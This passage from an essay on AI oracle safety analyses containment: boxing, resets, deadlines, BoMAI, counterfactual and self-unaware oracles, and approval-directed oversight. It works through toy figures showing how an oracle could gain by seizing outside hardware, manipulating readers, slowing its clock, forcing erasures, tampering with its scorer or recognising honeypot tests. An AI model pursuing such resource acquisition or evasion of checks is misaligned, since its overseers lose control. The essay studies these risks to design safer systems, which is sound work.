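| 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000.5 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 505 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

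Inner search is barely worth having with two kinds of task, but with 200, training does best to devote everything to it. A general oracle, which must answer questions about anything, is at the bottom of the table or beyond it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, including that every kind of task needs completely different behaviour. Real questions overlap a lot, so the effective *N* is smaller than the number of subjects people ask about.

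They also suggest that a system's design affects whether it learns to search. A limit on how long a network can compute should favour rules of thumb over search, while pressure to keep the network simple should favour search, since a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. An oracle with hours to think about each question has more room for an inner search than one that must reply at once.

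A trained system's inner objective may differ from the objective used to train it. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a system trained to reach the door of a maze, where the door in every training maze happens to be red. The system might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and would score the same in training either way. The difference would show only in a maze with a blue door and some other red object. An oracle trained to give accurate answers could similarly learn to seek something that accompanied accuracy in training, such as its graders' approval.

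A program that runs an inner search will not necessarily act outside the computer. A chess program that searches for moves is an optimizer by this definition, but its search does not cover its power supply. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search methods extend to the real world, and they wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous ones. To act outside the computer, a mesa-optimizer, a simulated minister or a self-written program would have to meet the same four conditions as Bostrom's software.

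But the oracle's designers may have less control over whether it does. They might give the oracle a horizon of one question and a criterion that counts only steps of computation. Training might not instil that criterion, though, and a program that the oracle runs could have neither restriction. The designers have more control over which actions are available, because a program inside the computer can use only the computer's connections. If the only connection is a screen, the simulated minister, like the oracle, can act only through the screen.

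## Which limits on an oracle's surroundings still hold if it steers its own computation?

Builders can confine a computer without understanding the program it runs. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* calls such measures capability control because they limit what an oracle can do without changing its goals. The paper also warns that an oracle rewarded for accuracy might seek real-world resources to answer better. Stuart Russell predicted the same of capable systems in general, writing in 2014 that such a system would acquire computing resources "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task" (quoted in Taylor et al., 2016).

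A limit on the oracle's surroundings can remove the actions that would get it those resources or its reason for wanting them, but some popular limits remove neither.

### Walls and cables

Physical isolation is the most basic limit. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests filling the oracle's metal cage with inert gas, keeping moving parts away from it, and burying everything in a concrete bunker, perhaps with explosives that a gatekeeper could set off. He trusts "dumb" precautions more than clever ones because an oracle might outwit an advanced lock, but without limbs it can't break down a wall.

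Isolation removes some of an oracle's available actions without changing how much it would gain from them. Without a network connection, the two-check oracle can't halve its costs by taking over the computer in the next office. But that computer would still be worth 0.0044 to it, so if a technician later plugs in a cable, taking over the computer will again rank above asking permission.

With the neighbour's computer out of reach, the oracle still has two options. It can use the idle processor in its own machine, which is harmless, or use its answers to ask its owner for a faster one. Blocking the neighbour's computer moves that request up one place in the oracle's ranking of options, so effective isolation can give an oracle more reason to try to influence the people who read its answers.

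### A one-word answer

Owners can narrow the answer channel by permitting only "yes", "no" and "undetermined". Armstrong expects this to slow manipulation considerably. A single 100-character answer, with 27 possible characters, allows as many messages as 300 of these three-way replies, since 27^100 equals 3^300. If the owners also ask for the first three digits of a probability, each reply can carry more information, though Armstrong notes that they may then need fewer follow-up questions. He adds that even very short answers can steer human development through their recommendations.

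Restricting an oracle's output does not restrict its computation. The oracle in the yes/no example already gives one-word answers, and its owner sees a single word whether it runs a dozen checks or two dozen. The restriction applies only after the oracle has chosen its computations, so it doesn't remove the actions the oracle might take while working or the reason to take them.

Limiting the wheat oracle to three permitted replies can even remove a harmless option. When it runs out of memory, it can no longer print a request for more, only "undetermined". Its owners then can't tell whether it lacked memory or data, or whether the question had no answer.

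### Deadlines and clocks

A deadline removes the reason for slow plans, at least for an oracle that cares only about the current question. If the answer is due at noon on Tuesday, a processor that arrives on Thursday is no help. But a deadline strengthens the reason for plans that work in time, because speed is more valuable when time is scarce.

A deadline also depends on how time is measured. Armstrong says defining space and time is the biggest challenge in writing rules for an oracle, and he calls an oracle that can freely redefine its own chronology a security risk. He gives the example, which he admits is trivial, of an oracle that sees nothing wrong with painlessly killing someone who would die in a microsecond anyway, if some good comes of it. Such an oracle should not be able to decide that a millennium counts as a second.

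Suppose an oracle that chooses its computations must answer before a clock reads sixty minutes, and it can influence the clock. Slowing the clock would give it time for more checks and so a better answer, which gives it a reason to slow the clock. If a separate timer that it can't influence cuts the power after an hour, extra time would be just as useful to the oracle, but it would have no way to get any.

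Armstrong suggests that a system could be trained to recognise time by the ticking of a clock, so its designers would not have to define time. But the system might learn to respect the ticks rather than the time.

### Virtual worlds and narrow domains

Designers can run an oracle on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, and run that inside further virtual machines. The oracle may then mistake more software for the outside world. Armstrong thinks this is most useful for a highly technical oracle that answers highly technical questions. That seems right, because an oracle can answer a question about prime numbers without any facts about the real world. To forecast the wheat harvest it needs such facts, and each one gives it evidence about where it really is.

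An oracle in a virtual world still has a reason to seek resources. If it would take over the computer in the next office, it would take over a simulated one instead, which harms nobody and gives the developers important information about its behaviour. Armstrong discusses a similar test, in which developers leave extra resources or information where they have ordered the oracle not to go. He considers the test important during early development but nearly useless against a superintelligence, which would recognise such an obvious trap. Passing is therefore weaker evidence of safety the more capable the oracle is, though a failure would be informative at any level of ability.

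Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also consider restricting an oracle to a narrow domain. This can remove both actions and the reasons to take them, if the restriction covers what the system learns and does as well as what people ask it. Suppose an oracle only designs lenses and has learned only optics. Like the chess engine, it has no model of the processors it runs on, so it can't plan to get more of them.

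Keeping a general oracle ignorant is much harder. Armstrong ranks limits on input below both resets and virtual worlds, because a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any question. He again uses Kolmogorov complexity to argue that nobody can calculate exactly how much a message reveals to an ideal reasoner. A superintelligence would approximate that ideal better than we can, so we might reveal a lot without ever knowing it. The lens oracle is safer because it lacks general knowledge to combine with such clues, but that also prevents it from answering most of the questions people want an oracle for.

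### Wiping the memory

*Thinking inside the box* credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the idea of resetting an oracle after each answer. The reset stops the oracle from using later answers to gain resources for an earlier question. Suppose a drug company asks a hard question about a molecule on Monday and gets a provisional answer, then asks on Tuesday how to spend its equipment budget. An oracle still working on Monday's question could recommend more processors to help it finish. If it had been reset after Monday's answer, it would have no memory of the molecule.

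Resetting the oracle after each question removes a reason, sometimes a large one, to seek a lower penalty on checks. The two-check oracle had much to gain from a lower penalty only because it could spread the benefit over many questions. If it treats each question as the only one, halving the penalty gains it just 0.0074, and it should refuse any action that would lose it more than that. The oracle with unlimited checks gained far more on its first question, and a reset doesn't affect that gain. A single hard question could also keep an oracle busy for months, with no reset until the end.

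A reset erases the oracle's memory but not the criteria it uses to choose computations. Training might produce a system that favours accurate answers in general, including those that later runs will give. Such a system could have reason to help later runs even though its own memory will be erased. Owners may also weaken the reset by typing old answers back in to save effort.

Armstrong claims only that resets prevent "certain types of long term plans", but he still ranks them above virtual worlds and limits on input.

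### Help that arrives too late

Physical isolation and a short planning horizon can contain a system better together than either does alone. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI, an algorithm that learns from rewards. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, types replies, and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. No information leaves while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

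BoMAI chooses its text to maximise reward in the current episode only. By the time that text can affect anything outside, the operator has already given all the rewards for the episode. Power over the outside world would come too late to increase that reward, so any power BoMAI seeks is within the box.

This works only if BoMAI believes that events after the door opens can't change its reward. The follow-up paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also stresses this. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer, which later events could still change, rather than the number the operator gave.

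Cohen and colleagues address this by biasing BoMAI toward models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, for example, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. A model can use less memory by representing the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, and an agent has no reason to influence a world it believes is frozen. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches one.

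The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also applies only in the long run. For the early period, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that well before BoMAI knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans, it will learn that an open door ends its rewards.

A larger gap in the result is that it doesn't cover meta-level agency, the system's choices about which calculations to do. BoMAI's only actions are strings of text, and the theory assumes that it can carry out its calculations, which include simulating the entire world alongside many alternatives. No real computer could do this, so a practical version would have to make those choices.

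### What a fixed budget does

Designers could instead give an oracle a fixed budget of computation. Suppose the yes/no oracle may run only one check, and checks within its budget carry no penalty. Its accuracy is 0.600, the same as with no checks, because one result never changes its answer. A second check would raise its accuracy to 0.648. The budget therefore makes an extra check worth 0.048, or 0.033 if the usual penalties apply.

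Larger budgets reduce this value but don't remove it:

| Checks allowed | Best accuracy | Gain from two more checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.648 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.753 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.826 | 0.011 |

A penalty for each check can remove the oracle's reason to want a bigger budget. With a penalty of 0.04, the oracle would answer at once whether its budget was one check or a thousand. But a penalty gives an oracle reason to want a smaller penalty per check. A budget gives an oracle reason to want more checks unless the oracle would never use up the budget, in which case it doesn't limit anything.

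A binding budget therefore has to work as a barrier, because the oracle has no reason to respect the limit unless its designers have managed to build it into the oracle's goals. An instruction to "use at most one check" is enough only if the oracle prioritizes following it over finding a better answer.

*Containment Verification* (2026) makes a useful distinction here. Many safety methods act on the AI itself, such as training it on human feedback or monitoring its reasoning, and any assurance they provide depends on how the AI has learned to behave. Other methods act on the container, the layer of software between the AI and whatever it could affect. To verify a container, *Containment Verification* replaces the AI with a stand-in that may attempt any action the interface can express. If the container passes, its guarantee holds for a friendly AI and a hostile one alike. (The stand-in is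 called a "havoc oracle", although it has nothing to do with answering questions.)

This is the right standard for a budget, but it isn't easy to meet. A container can enforce limits only on what passes through it. If the oracle runs its checks inside its own process, the container may be unable to count them and may have to limit something cruder, such as total processor time. The proof also doesn't cover physical effects that bypass the interface, so the oracle would still need its metal cage.

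### Where does the oracle's own computation end?

A rule that forbids an oracle to expand its own computation is unclear unless it defines expansion. A mathematician who multiplies two long numbers on paper can do more than she could in her head, and we could describe this as expanding her mind or as using a tool. The distinction matters little in her case, because she will stop after a few sheets. An oracle that saves results to a disk also adds to its memory, and so does one that fills a warehouse with disks. A rule that forbids the warehouse because it adds memory would also forbid a notepad.

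The rule "Don't perform experiments" has the same problem. An oracle performs an experiment of a sort when it simulates a bridge at different wind speeds, or when it tries two ways of solving an equation to see which is faster. Forbidding all of this would leave it unable to choose its computations sensibly.

Armstrong shows how much proper definitions of "the oracle" and "staying in the box" would have to cover. "The oracle" would include the machine, every copy of its code, even slightly modified ones, any code that behaves similarly, and any collection of smaller programs that together behave as the oracle would. "Staying in the box" would have to permit waste heat to leave the box but forbid the oracle to send out a laser beam. The definitions would also have to remain valid as science advances. If the oracle discovered a theory of physics in which electrons don't exist, it might conclude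 that rules about electrons no longer meant anything. Armstrong mentions a rule limiting the oracle to specific resources, but adds "if we can define those".

Physically confining the oracle to a room avoids most of these questions. It can use the notepad if the notepad is in the room, and it can't reach the warehouse, which is outside. The builders have already chosen what equipment the oracle can use, so nobody has to decide what counts as part of its mind.

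The difficult case is when people do some of the oracle's computation. If the oracle asks its owner to look up a figure or work out a sum, and he types in the result, part of the computation has happened in his head, outside the oracle's containment, and he may not think of himself as extra hardware. A single sum is harmless, but a research institute that runs calculations for its oracle all day has become a large part of the system that answers the questions.

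### Why isolation is still worth having

Armstrong calls his review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise". He thinks builders should always use physical controls, but that these controls are not enough. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites *Thinking inside the box* for the point that isolating an oracle offers little guarantee of safety if its aims conflict with its users'.

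Yet Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom think oracles are probably safer than unrestricted AI, though in the abstract of their joint paper they write only that oracles "might be" safer. In a companion paper, Armstrong calls them "strictly safer". This is not a contradiction, because a precaution can reduce a danger without guaranteeing safety.

A simple argument for "strictly safer" reverses Gwern's proof about agents and tools. Without a box, a system could still do any harm it could do from inside one, since it could always choose to communicate only through a screen, and it would have other options too. Armstrong's example is an AI with access to a manufacturing base, which would have countless clever ways to escape physically. He calls preventing these "a definite achievement".

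Isolation also addresses the objection about meta-level agency better than it addresses social engineering, which works through answers, the one channel every oracle must have. Walls, power limits and the absence of network cables protect well against an oracle that tries to acquire hardware while it works, even if nobody understands how it chooses its computations.

The argument for "strictly safer" assumes that people treat a boxed system the same way as an unrestricted one. They may instead trust it more, ask it for plans they would never accept from an unrestricted AI, and carry them out for it. A company might also build a very capable system only because it has a box to put it in, in which case the fair comparison is with not building the system.

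## Can an oracle be built with no reason to act beyond its answer?

Containment can stop an oracle from taking over another computer, but it doesn't remove the oracle's reason to do so. Designers could try to remove that reason by changing what the oracle aims at, what it believes about itself, or who judges its reasoning steps. If they succeeded, a flaw in the containment would matter much less.

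### A goal of having no effects

The simplest proposal is to give an oracle the goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, an imagined proponent assigns infinite negative utility to any other effect. Yudkowsky replies that a computer affects the world whenever it computes. Electrons move through its transistors, and the moving parts of a hard drive exert a tiny gravitational pull on everything nearby. That pull may shift an object outside the room by only the width of a neutron, but chaotic systems such as the weather amplify small disturbances, so the drive might eventually change a hurricane's course.

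The oracle therefore can't achieve this goal. Every option, including answering at once, has a utility of minus infinity, so the goal gives it no reason to prefer one to another. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a forbidden effect would cause this problem.

Yudkowsky admits that he chose a silly version of the proposal, though he had heard people make it. A designer could instead use a finite penalty that grows with the size of the effect. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the electricity the oracle uses. Each check then carries a penalty, as in the theory of metareasoning, and the oracle would gain from a more efficient processor. To discourage it from taking over someone else's computer, the designer would also have to define which changes to that computer count as effects. The exception for answers is hard to define too. Yudkowsky argues that "the way the programmers meant them"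 isn't a natural category for a machine, but he doesn't claim that nobody could build an oracle.

### Indifference and impatience

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss narrower changes to an oracle's motives, including indifference and steep discounting. To make an oracle indifferent to an event, designers adjust its score so that it neither gains nor loses from the event. For example, the two-check oracle gains 0.0074 per question if a faster processor halves its penalties, so its designers could deduct 0.0074 from its score for each question it answers with one. It would then have no reason to seek or avoid a faster processor. But designers can do this only for events they anticipate. If they adjust the score for faster processors but forget about borrowed ones, the oracle still has a reason to borrow a processor.

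With steep discounting, a reward is worth much less the later it comes. Suppose an answer with an expected score of 0.9 takes ten seconds to compute, or five with a faster processor. If a reward loses 0.1% of its value each second, the faster processor raises the answer's value from 0.891 to 0.896. At 10% each second, it raises the value from 0.314 to 0.531. Steep discounting discourages investments that would bring benefits over the next thousand questions, but it makes speed on the current question far more valuable. At either rate, the oracle would gain by getting the processor if doing so took less than five seconds.

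### A score for answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, separate an oracle's score from its effect on readers. They make the pessimistic assumption that at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle, and that release would give it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose that answer. Their "counterfactual oracle" would not, because it works as follows:

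1. Somebody asks for the value of a measurable quantity *F*, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer *o*.
3. With a small probability, a random event *E*, called an erasure, hides the answer from everybody. An automatic system waits for the true value of *F* and scores the answer against it.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.

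The reward is

*R* = *I_E* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I_E* is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle does best on average by reporting the expected value of *F*. One such rule is −(*F* − *o*)². If a share will be worth either 10 or 20 with equal probability, an answer of 15 has an average score of −25, while an answer of 10 has an average score of −50.

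The oracle maximises its reward by reporting what it expects *F* to be if nobody reads the answer. Persuading its readers to release it would gain it nothing, because by the time anybody reads the answer, its reward is already zero.

The design also gives the bank-run question from earlier a single accurate answer. An ordinary predictor could announce a 1% or a 99% probability of collapse and be right either way. A counterfactual oracle would announce the probability that the bank would collapse if depositors heard no forecast, although that probability may be wrong once they hear it.

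Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. When people read it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network forecast 6. Training reduced the network's error to zero on unread forecasts, but not on the ones people read. If the network had been rewarded for accuracy on forecasts that people read, forecasting 10.5 for the same company would have maximized its reward, because the company would then have earned 10.5.

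The method works only for questions that an automatic system can later check. An oracle's assessment of a medical treatment is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The method also requires that people not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

### What the unread score still rewards

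Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers and can't acquire hardware while it works. Without that assumption, the oracle could still raise its score by gaining computing power, because running more checks makes even an unread forecast more accurate. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether its answer will be erased, so it has reason to compute in the same way for every question, including those whose answers people will read.

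If an erasure happens for 1% of questions, the two-check oracle gains only 0.000074 per question from halving its penalties, a hundredth of the previous amount. But if the penalties for all its actions also count only after an erasure, they shrink by the same factor. The oracle's options then keep the same ranking, with taking over the neighbour's computer still ahead of asking for a faster processor.

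The designers could avoid this by penalising outside actions on every question. Taking over the neighbour's computer would then lose the oracle 0.003 to gain 0.000074. The designers would still have to recognise outside actions in order to penalise them. They must also not penalise checks in the same way. If every check carried a penalty of 0.01 whether or not an erasure happened, the two-check plan would raise the expected reward by only 0.00048 and incur an average penalty of 0.0148, so the oracle would answer without running any checks.

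The guarantee also covers only the influence of the answer itself. It relies on an unread answer having no effect on *F*, but the work of producing the answer can still change *F*. For example, an oracle forecasting a company's sales might take over the company's servers to get more computing power. If this stopped the company from selling anything, the oracle could easily forecast sales of zero.

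The random draw gives the oracle a new reason to act. Suppose the oracle gets 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and has a 60% chance of being right without any checks. Its expected reward is 0.006, because it gets a score only 1% of the time. If it could make an erasure certain, its expected reward would rise to 0.6, a gain thousands of times larger than it would get by halving its penalties. Under the rule −(*F* − *o*)², by contrast, no score is above zero, so an oracle with imperfect forecasts would do best to prevent erasures. Designers could add a constant so that a typical forecast scores about zero, but they would have to know how hard each question was. Otherwise, they must again rely on the box to keep the draw out of the oracle's reach.

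Commenting on his own proposal in *Epiphenomenal Oracles Ignore Holes in the Box*, SilentCal (2018) notes that the counterfactual design "puts no constraints on how it gets that answer". He sees no way to extend the design's method to the oracle's reasoning.

### Choosing from a list

The other design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* is the "low-bandwidth oracle", which picks its answer from a list that people have judged safe. A short list, like a one-word limit, only restricts what the oracle can communicate, so Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that it optimize only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

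Two oracles could do the same. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so its answer needs ten bits. They ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they can check only the complete answer, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore split a question only if people can check each part before asking for the next.

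People always read this oracle's answer, so it suits questions whose best answer stays the same once people know it. It can also handle questions whose answers have no obvious way to be scored. For example, to find out which research project deserves funding, people could fund the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out.

The oracle still selects its own computations, and the design doesn't limit how, but one of the suggested rewards limits how much it can gain from extra computing. If the oracle picks the share that performs *r*-th best out of *n*, its reward is (*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1). On a list of 1,024 shares, picking the tenth best gives a reward of 0.991, so an oracle that good could gain less than 0.009 from any amount of extra computing. A weaker oracle would have more to gain, since a random choice gives a reward of 0.5 on average.

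### Training on randomly chosen questions

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains that the counterfactual oracle is close to ordinary supervised learning, in which a training process compares a system's output with a label, the correct answer, and adjusts the system to reduce the difference. An erasure means the current question has become a training example. The oracle's output must not influence the label, and training continues while the oracle is in use.

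The argument for choosing the examples at random comes from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't predict which questions will become training examples, there can be no noticeable difference between those questions and the rest. A system that behaves well on the training examples should therefore behave well on the other questions.

The same holds for how the system chooses computations. Training strengthens whatever habits make unread answers more accurate, and the system then applies those habits to every question. Here the trained network selects the computations, as in the predictor that Langosco described, and the random draw does nothing to discourage this.

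Wei Dai originally thought the oracle couldn't interfere with its own score if a simple, protected program compared its output with the label. Alex Turner objected that the oracle's predictions can still affect the program, because it is a physical system. Wei Dai then distinguished several kinds of system that training might produce. One tries to lower the number that the program calculates, and would tamper with the program if it could. Another tries to reduce the actual difference between its output and the label, but might do so by changing the label. If no tampering occurred during training, both would behave like an honest predictor. He concluded that developers would need a system that ignores any influence it has on the label, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

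An oracle that cares only about the current question might still have an interest in hardware. Ofer, another commenter, imagines an oracle that causes many copies of itself to run on very reliable machines, so that the current run will probably turn out to be one of the successful copies. The risk is far-fetched, since the oracle would have to reason very strangely about which copy it was, and Ofer agreed that the behaviour would be penalised if it appeared during training.

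Whether training produces an oracle whose goals concern only the current question depends on the training method. Ofer describes a method that leaves a network unchanged after a success and sets all its internal numbers at random after a failure. Each update depends only on the latest question, but in the long run the method favours networks that keep succeeding, including any that prepare for later questions by acquiring more memory. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network towards what would have done better on the current question, and so away from sacrificing performance on that question to do better on later ones. Ofer later withdrew the suggestion that his argument applied to common methods, but another commenter thought that systems with longer horizons might still be simpler, or easier for training to find.

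Limited computing power creates another problem for this design. Wei Dai asks what happens when an oracle can't predict a person exactly and has to approximate. It might predict a humanlike agent with values that no human has, and its choice of approximation would then affect whose advice people received.

### Believing that its actions have no effects

SilentCal would change the oracle's beliefs without changing how it is scored. The oracle would be certain that it is epiphenomenal, meaning that nothing it does can affect the world it observes. It would still give correct answers because it values having a correct answer in its output, whether or not it expects anyone to read that output.

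The idea comes from a flaw in AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent. AIXI doesn't model itself as part of the world, so it can't predict that dropping an anvil on its own computer would stop it from working. The flaw would be a serious problem for a robot, but SilentCal suggests deliberately using it in an oracle, which has few opportunities to damage its own computer.

In one of SilentCal's examples, an oracle has a calculation that would take too long on its own hardware. It accidentally creates a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, which does the calculation and sends back the result. The oracle can't conclude that it caused this, so SilentCal expects it to infer that the world contains a second AI just like it. It might work out how that AI could escape, but it would see no point in trying to escape itself. If an escape attempt used as much computation as one check,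 the oracle would value it at −0.01, the penalty with no benefit.

This design addresses the objection about meta-level agency more directly than the counterfactual oracle does. Its oracle selects its own computations but has no reason to select any for their effects on the outside world. However, it must keep two kinds of belief separate. To choose sensibly between checks, it has to expect that running a check will change what it knows. It must also believe that its actions change nothing physical, including its processor. SilentCal proposes that the oracle model its hardware logically, so that a check is a step in a calculation rather than a physical event. The theory of metareasoning treats checks the same way.

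The separation fails if the oracle learns by trial and error. SilentCal says his proposal could suit an explicitly Bayesian design like AIXI, but not a system that tries things at random and repeats whatever works. Such a system could learn to create botnets without having any belief about what causes them. He also worries that an oracle with the right beliefs might build a helper program that learns this way. An oracle might also escape by imitation, doing what it thinks its imagined twin ought to do, though SilentCal expects that an agent that counts only the effects of its own actions would not.

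The false belief doesn't make the answers safe, so he would combine it with something like Armstrong's methods. He labels the idea "Likely wrong, but I don't know how". In the comments, Matthew Barnett adds that an AI with such a flawed understanding of the world could be especially dangerous if it escaped. SilentCal doubts this matters much, because an escaped AI with accurate beliefs would already be about as bad as possible.

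### A system with no concept of itself

Byrnes's early proposal, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, would give the system no concept of "me", rather than a false belief about itself. The system would learn to predict missing parts of a huge collection of data, such as everything on the internet. It might learn from the news that a supercomputer in Mexico was running an AI project without ever recognizing that it was that project. To look for a cancer treatment, people would have it describe the most likely future in which somebody finds one.

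Byrnes first argued that any system that computes its output deterministically from its input is unaware of itself, because a correct computation has the same result wherever it runs. A commenter objected that ordinary agents can also be deterministic programs, and that the argument would wrongly apply to humans too. Byrnes then marked his example as wrong. The objection is correct, because determinism means only that the same input leads to the same output. For example, the program that manages a laptop's battery is deterministic, yet it keeps track of the machine it runs on and dims the screen to save power.

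A system could also learn a concept of itself, since, as the same commenter pointed out, knowing that it affects the world can often help it predict the world. Byrnes had also claimed that an ideal predictor would contain no such knowledge. He corrected this too, because the predictor has to search for a good predictive program, and that program might represent itself even if the search does not. The commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but thought nobody knew how to build one.

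Byrnes does say in a footnote who would select the computations. He writes that programmers might have to create a mechanism for directing the system's attention, so that it models some parts of the world more accurately than others. He thinks they could do this by hand, but isn't "terribly confident about anything in this footnote". Hand-written rules might work for routine questions, but to find a cure for cancer, the system would have to decide which of countless biological details deserve attention. Byrnes's later account of invention relies on a learned value function for this kind of decision.

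He defends the proposal by distinguishing "Algorithm Land", where a program's variables and functions exist, from the "Real World" of atoms. Something that matters in one can be meaningless in the other. A brilliant chess move is just a pattern of transistors in the Real World, and a radio signal from the memory chips is just a series of operations in Algorithm Land. A program that plans only in Algorithm Land could therefore send a useful radio signal only by luck.

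One commenter replied with a story about a program whose goal is to fill its memory with zeros. It finds a security flaw by chance and writes zeros in other programs' memory. Then it finds the network, floods other computers with traffic to get more zeros back, and eventually produces enough radiation to kill all life on Earth. The early steps are plausible, because a program that repeats whatever produces zeros could exploit a security flaw without understanding it. The later steps require a series of improbable accidents, as the commenter admits. The commenter also recalls a more ordinary case of a program with no concept of itself acquiring resources, in which a system won a competition by claiming so much memory that it left too little for its rivals on the same machine.

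### Proving that an agent will be unambitious

Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI, the agent in a sealed room, will probably end up using only harmless, or "benign", models of the world. They call a model benign if its reward doesn't depend on any outside event that BoMAI's actions in the current episode affect. The proof rests mainly on two assumptions, one about which models BoMAI considers and the other about how much memory those models need.

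First, the true model of the world must be among those it considers. To guarantee this, Cohen and colleagues suggest including every computable model.

The other assumption is that accurate but harmful models need more memory than the true one. This matters because a harmful model may make the same predictions as the true one, in which case BoMAI can't reject it by observation, so the starting weights have to favour the true model. If all the models that need more memory than the true one together start with a thousandth of its weight, the chance that they keep regaining the lead forever is less than one in a thousand. A stronger penalty on memory reduces this chance further.

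But a strong penalty can slow learning. Suppose the true model needs 100 more cells of memory than a crude one. BoMAI needs about 100 bits of evidence to prefer the true model if each extra cell halves a model's weight, and about 664 bits if each extra cell divides the weight by 100.

As a first test of the memory assumption, Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that had scored above the median on OpenAI Gym, a collection of learning environments. The programs for larger environments used more memory. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, they say this result doesn't establish whether the assumption is true and mainly shows that researchers can test it. The result is weak evidence because the assumption has to hold for every accurate harmful model, and a single exception that uses little memory could invalidate the proof.

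BoMAI also needs human help to learn, so in some episodes a human mentor chooses its text. The probability of this is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain, up to a maximum of one. Since BoMAI begins with a finite amount to learn, the probability falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The rule for consulting the mentor resembles a value-of-computation rule, but the designers wrote it and BoMAI only follows it. In theory, BoMAI makes its other decisions with an optimal policy and never has to limit its computation.

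A practical version of BoMAI would have limited computation and could earn more reward with a better calculation. Persuading the operator to buy processors wouldn't help, because they would arrive after the episode had ended. But if the computer found a way to use outside hardware while the door was closed, it would benefit in time. BoMAI's motives therefore protect against slow plans that need the operator's help, but the room has to block any plan that could work within the episode without that help.

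### Letting people judge the thinking

Another approach is to change how the oracle selects its computations. In a comment on his post about counterfactual oracles, Wei Dai describes a proposal by Christiano in which a system does what it thinks a human would have told it to do if consulted. Christiano calls a broader class of such systems approval-directed agents. An oracle built this way could choose its next step by predicting which one an overseer would approve. A real overseer would judge randomly chosen steps, and the oracle would learn from those judgements. In a related method, process-based supervision, trainers reward individual reasoning steps instead of only the final answer.

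The oracle then chooses each step by predicting how a human overseer would judge it, instead of estimating how much the step will contribute. If the overseer would not approve of taking over a neighbour's computer, the oracle has no reason to do it, however much it would improve the answer. The designers don't have to list every forbidden action beforehand, because the overseer can object to a new one when it comes up.

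The main difficulty is that an oracle takes far more steps than an overseer can judge. An overseer who judges one step every ten seconds can judge 2,880 in an eight-hour day. An oracle making a thousand decisions a second takes that many steps in less than three seconds. Nearly all the approval therefore has to come from the oracle's prediction of the overseer's judgement. That prediction also takes computation, and something has to select those computations too. As with other forms of metareasoning, designers can end the regress with a simple rule at some level, but the overseer's judgement then does not guide choices below that level.

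The timing of the overseer's judgment also matters. If she waits to see whether a step led to a good answer, she may approve one that worked only because it secretly used somebody else's hardware. She avoids this by judging the step before she knows the result, but then she may reject useful steps she doesn't understand. This would be a serious loss on an open research problem, where the oracle might need a method no human has tried.

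### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI with two parts in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories to explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Neither part is supposed to have goals for what happens in the world, and the system does not plan to make its answers more accurate as a way of getting reward.

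The system still can't examine every possible theory, so some rule must determine which ones it considers. If it samples theories only according to their probability given the data, it does not choose them by their expected contribution to the answer. By the definition used so far, it would have no meta-level agency.

However, this can waste a lot of computation. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge is safe, and a theory with a 99% probability implies that it is, while one with a 1% probability implies that it will collapse. A system that samples theories by their probability would need 459 samples to have a 99% chance of considering the second theory. A system that chose by the value of computation could examine that theory first, because it might change the engineer's decision. Developers of a Scientist AI would therefore have a reason to let it choose computations by their value,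 but they would need to make sure that it could choose only which theories to examine and not which machines to use.

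## What do today's question-answering systems show?

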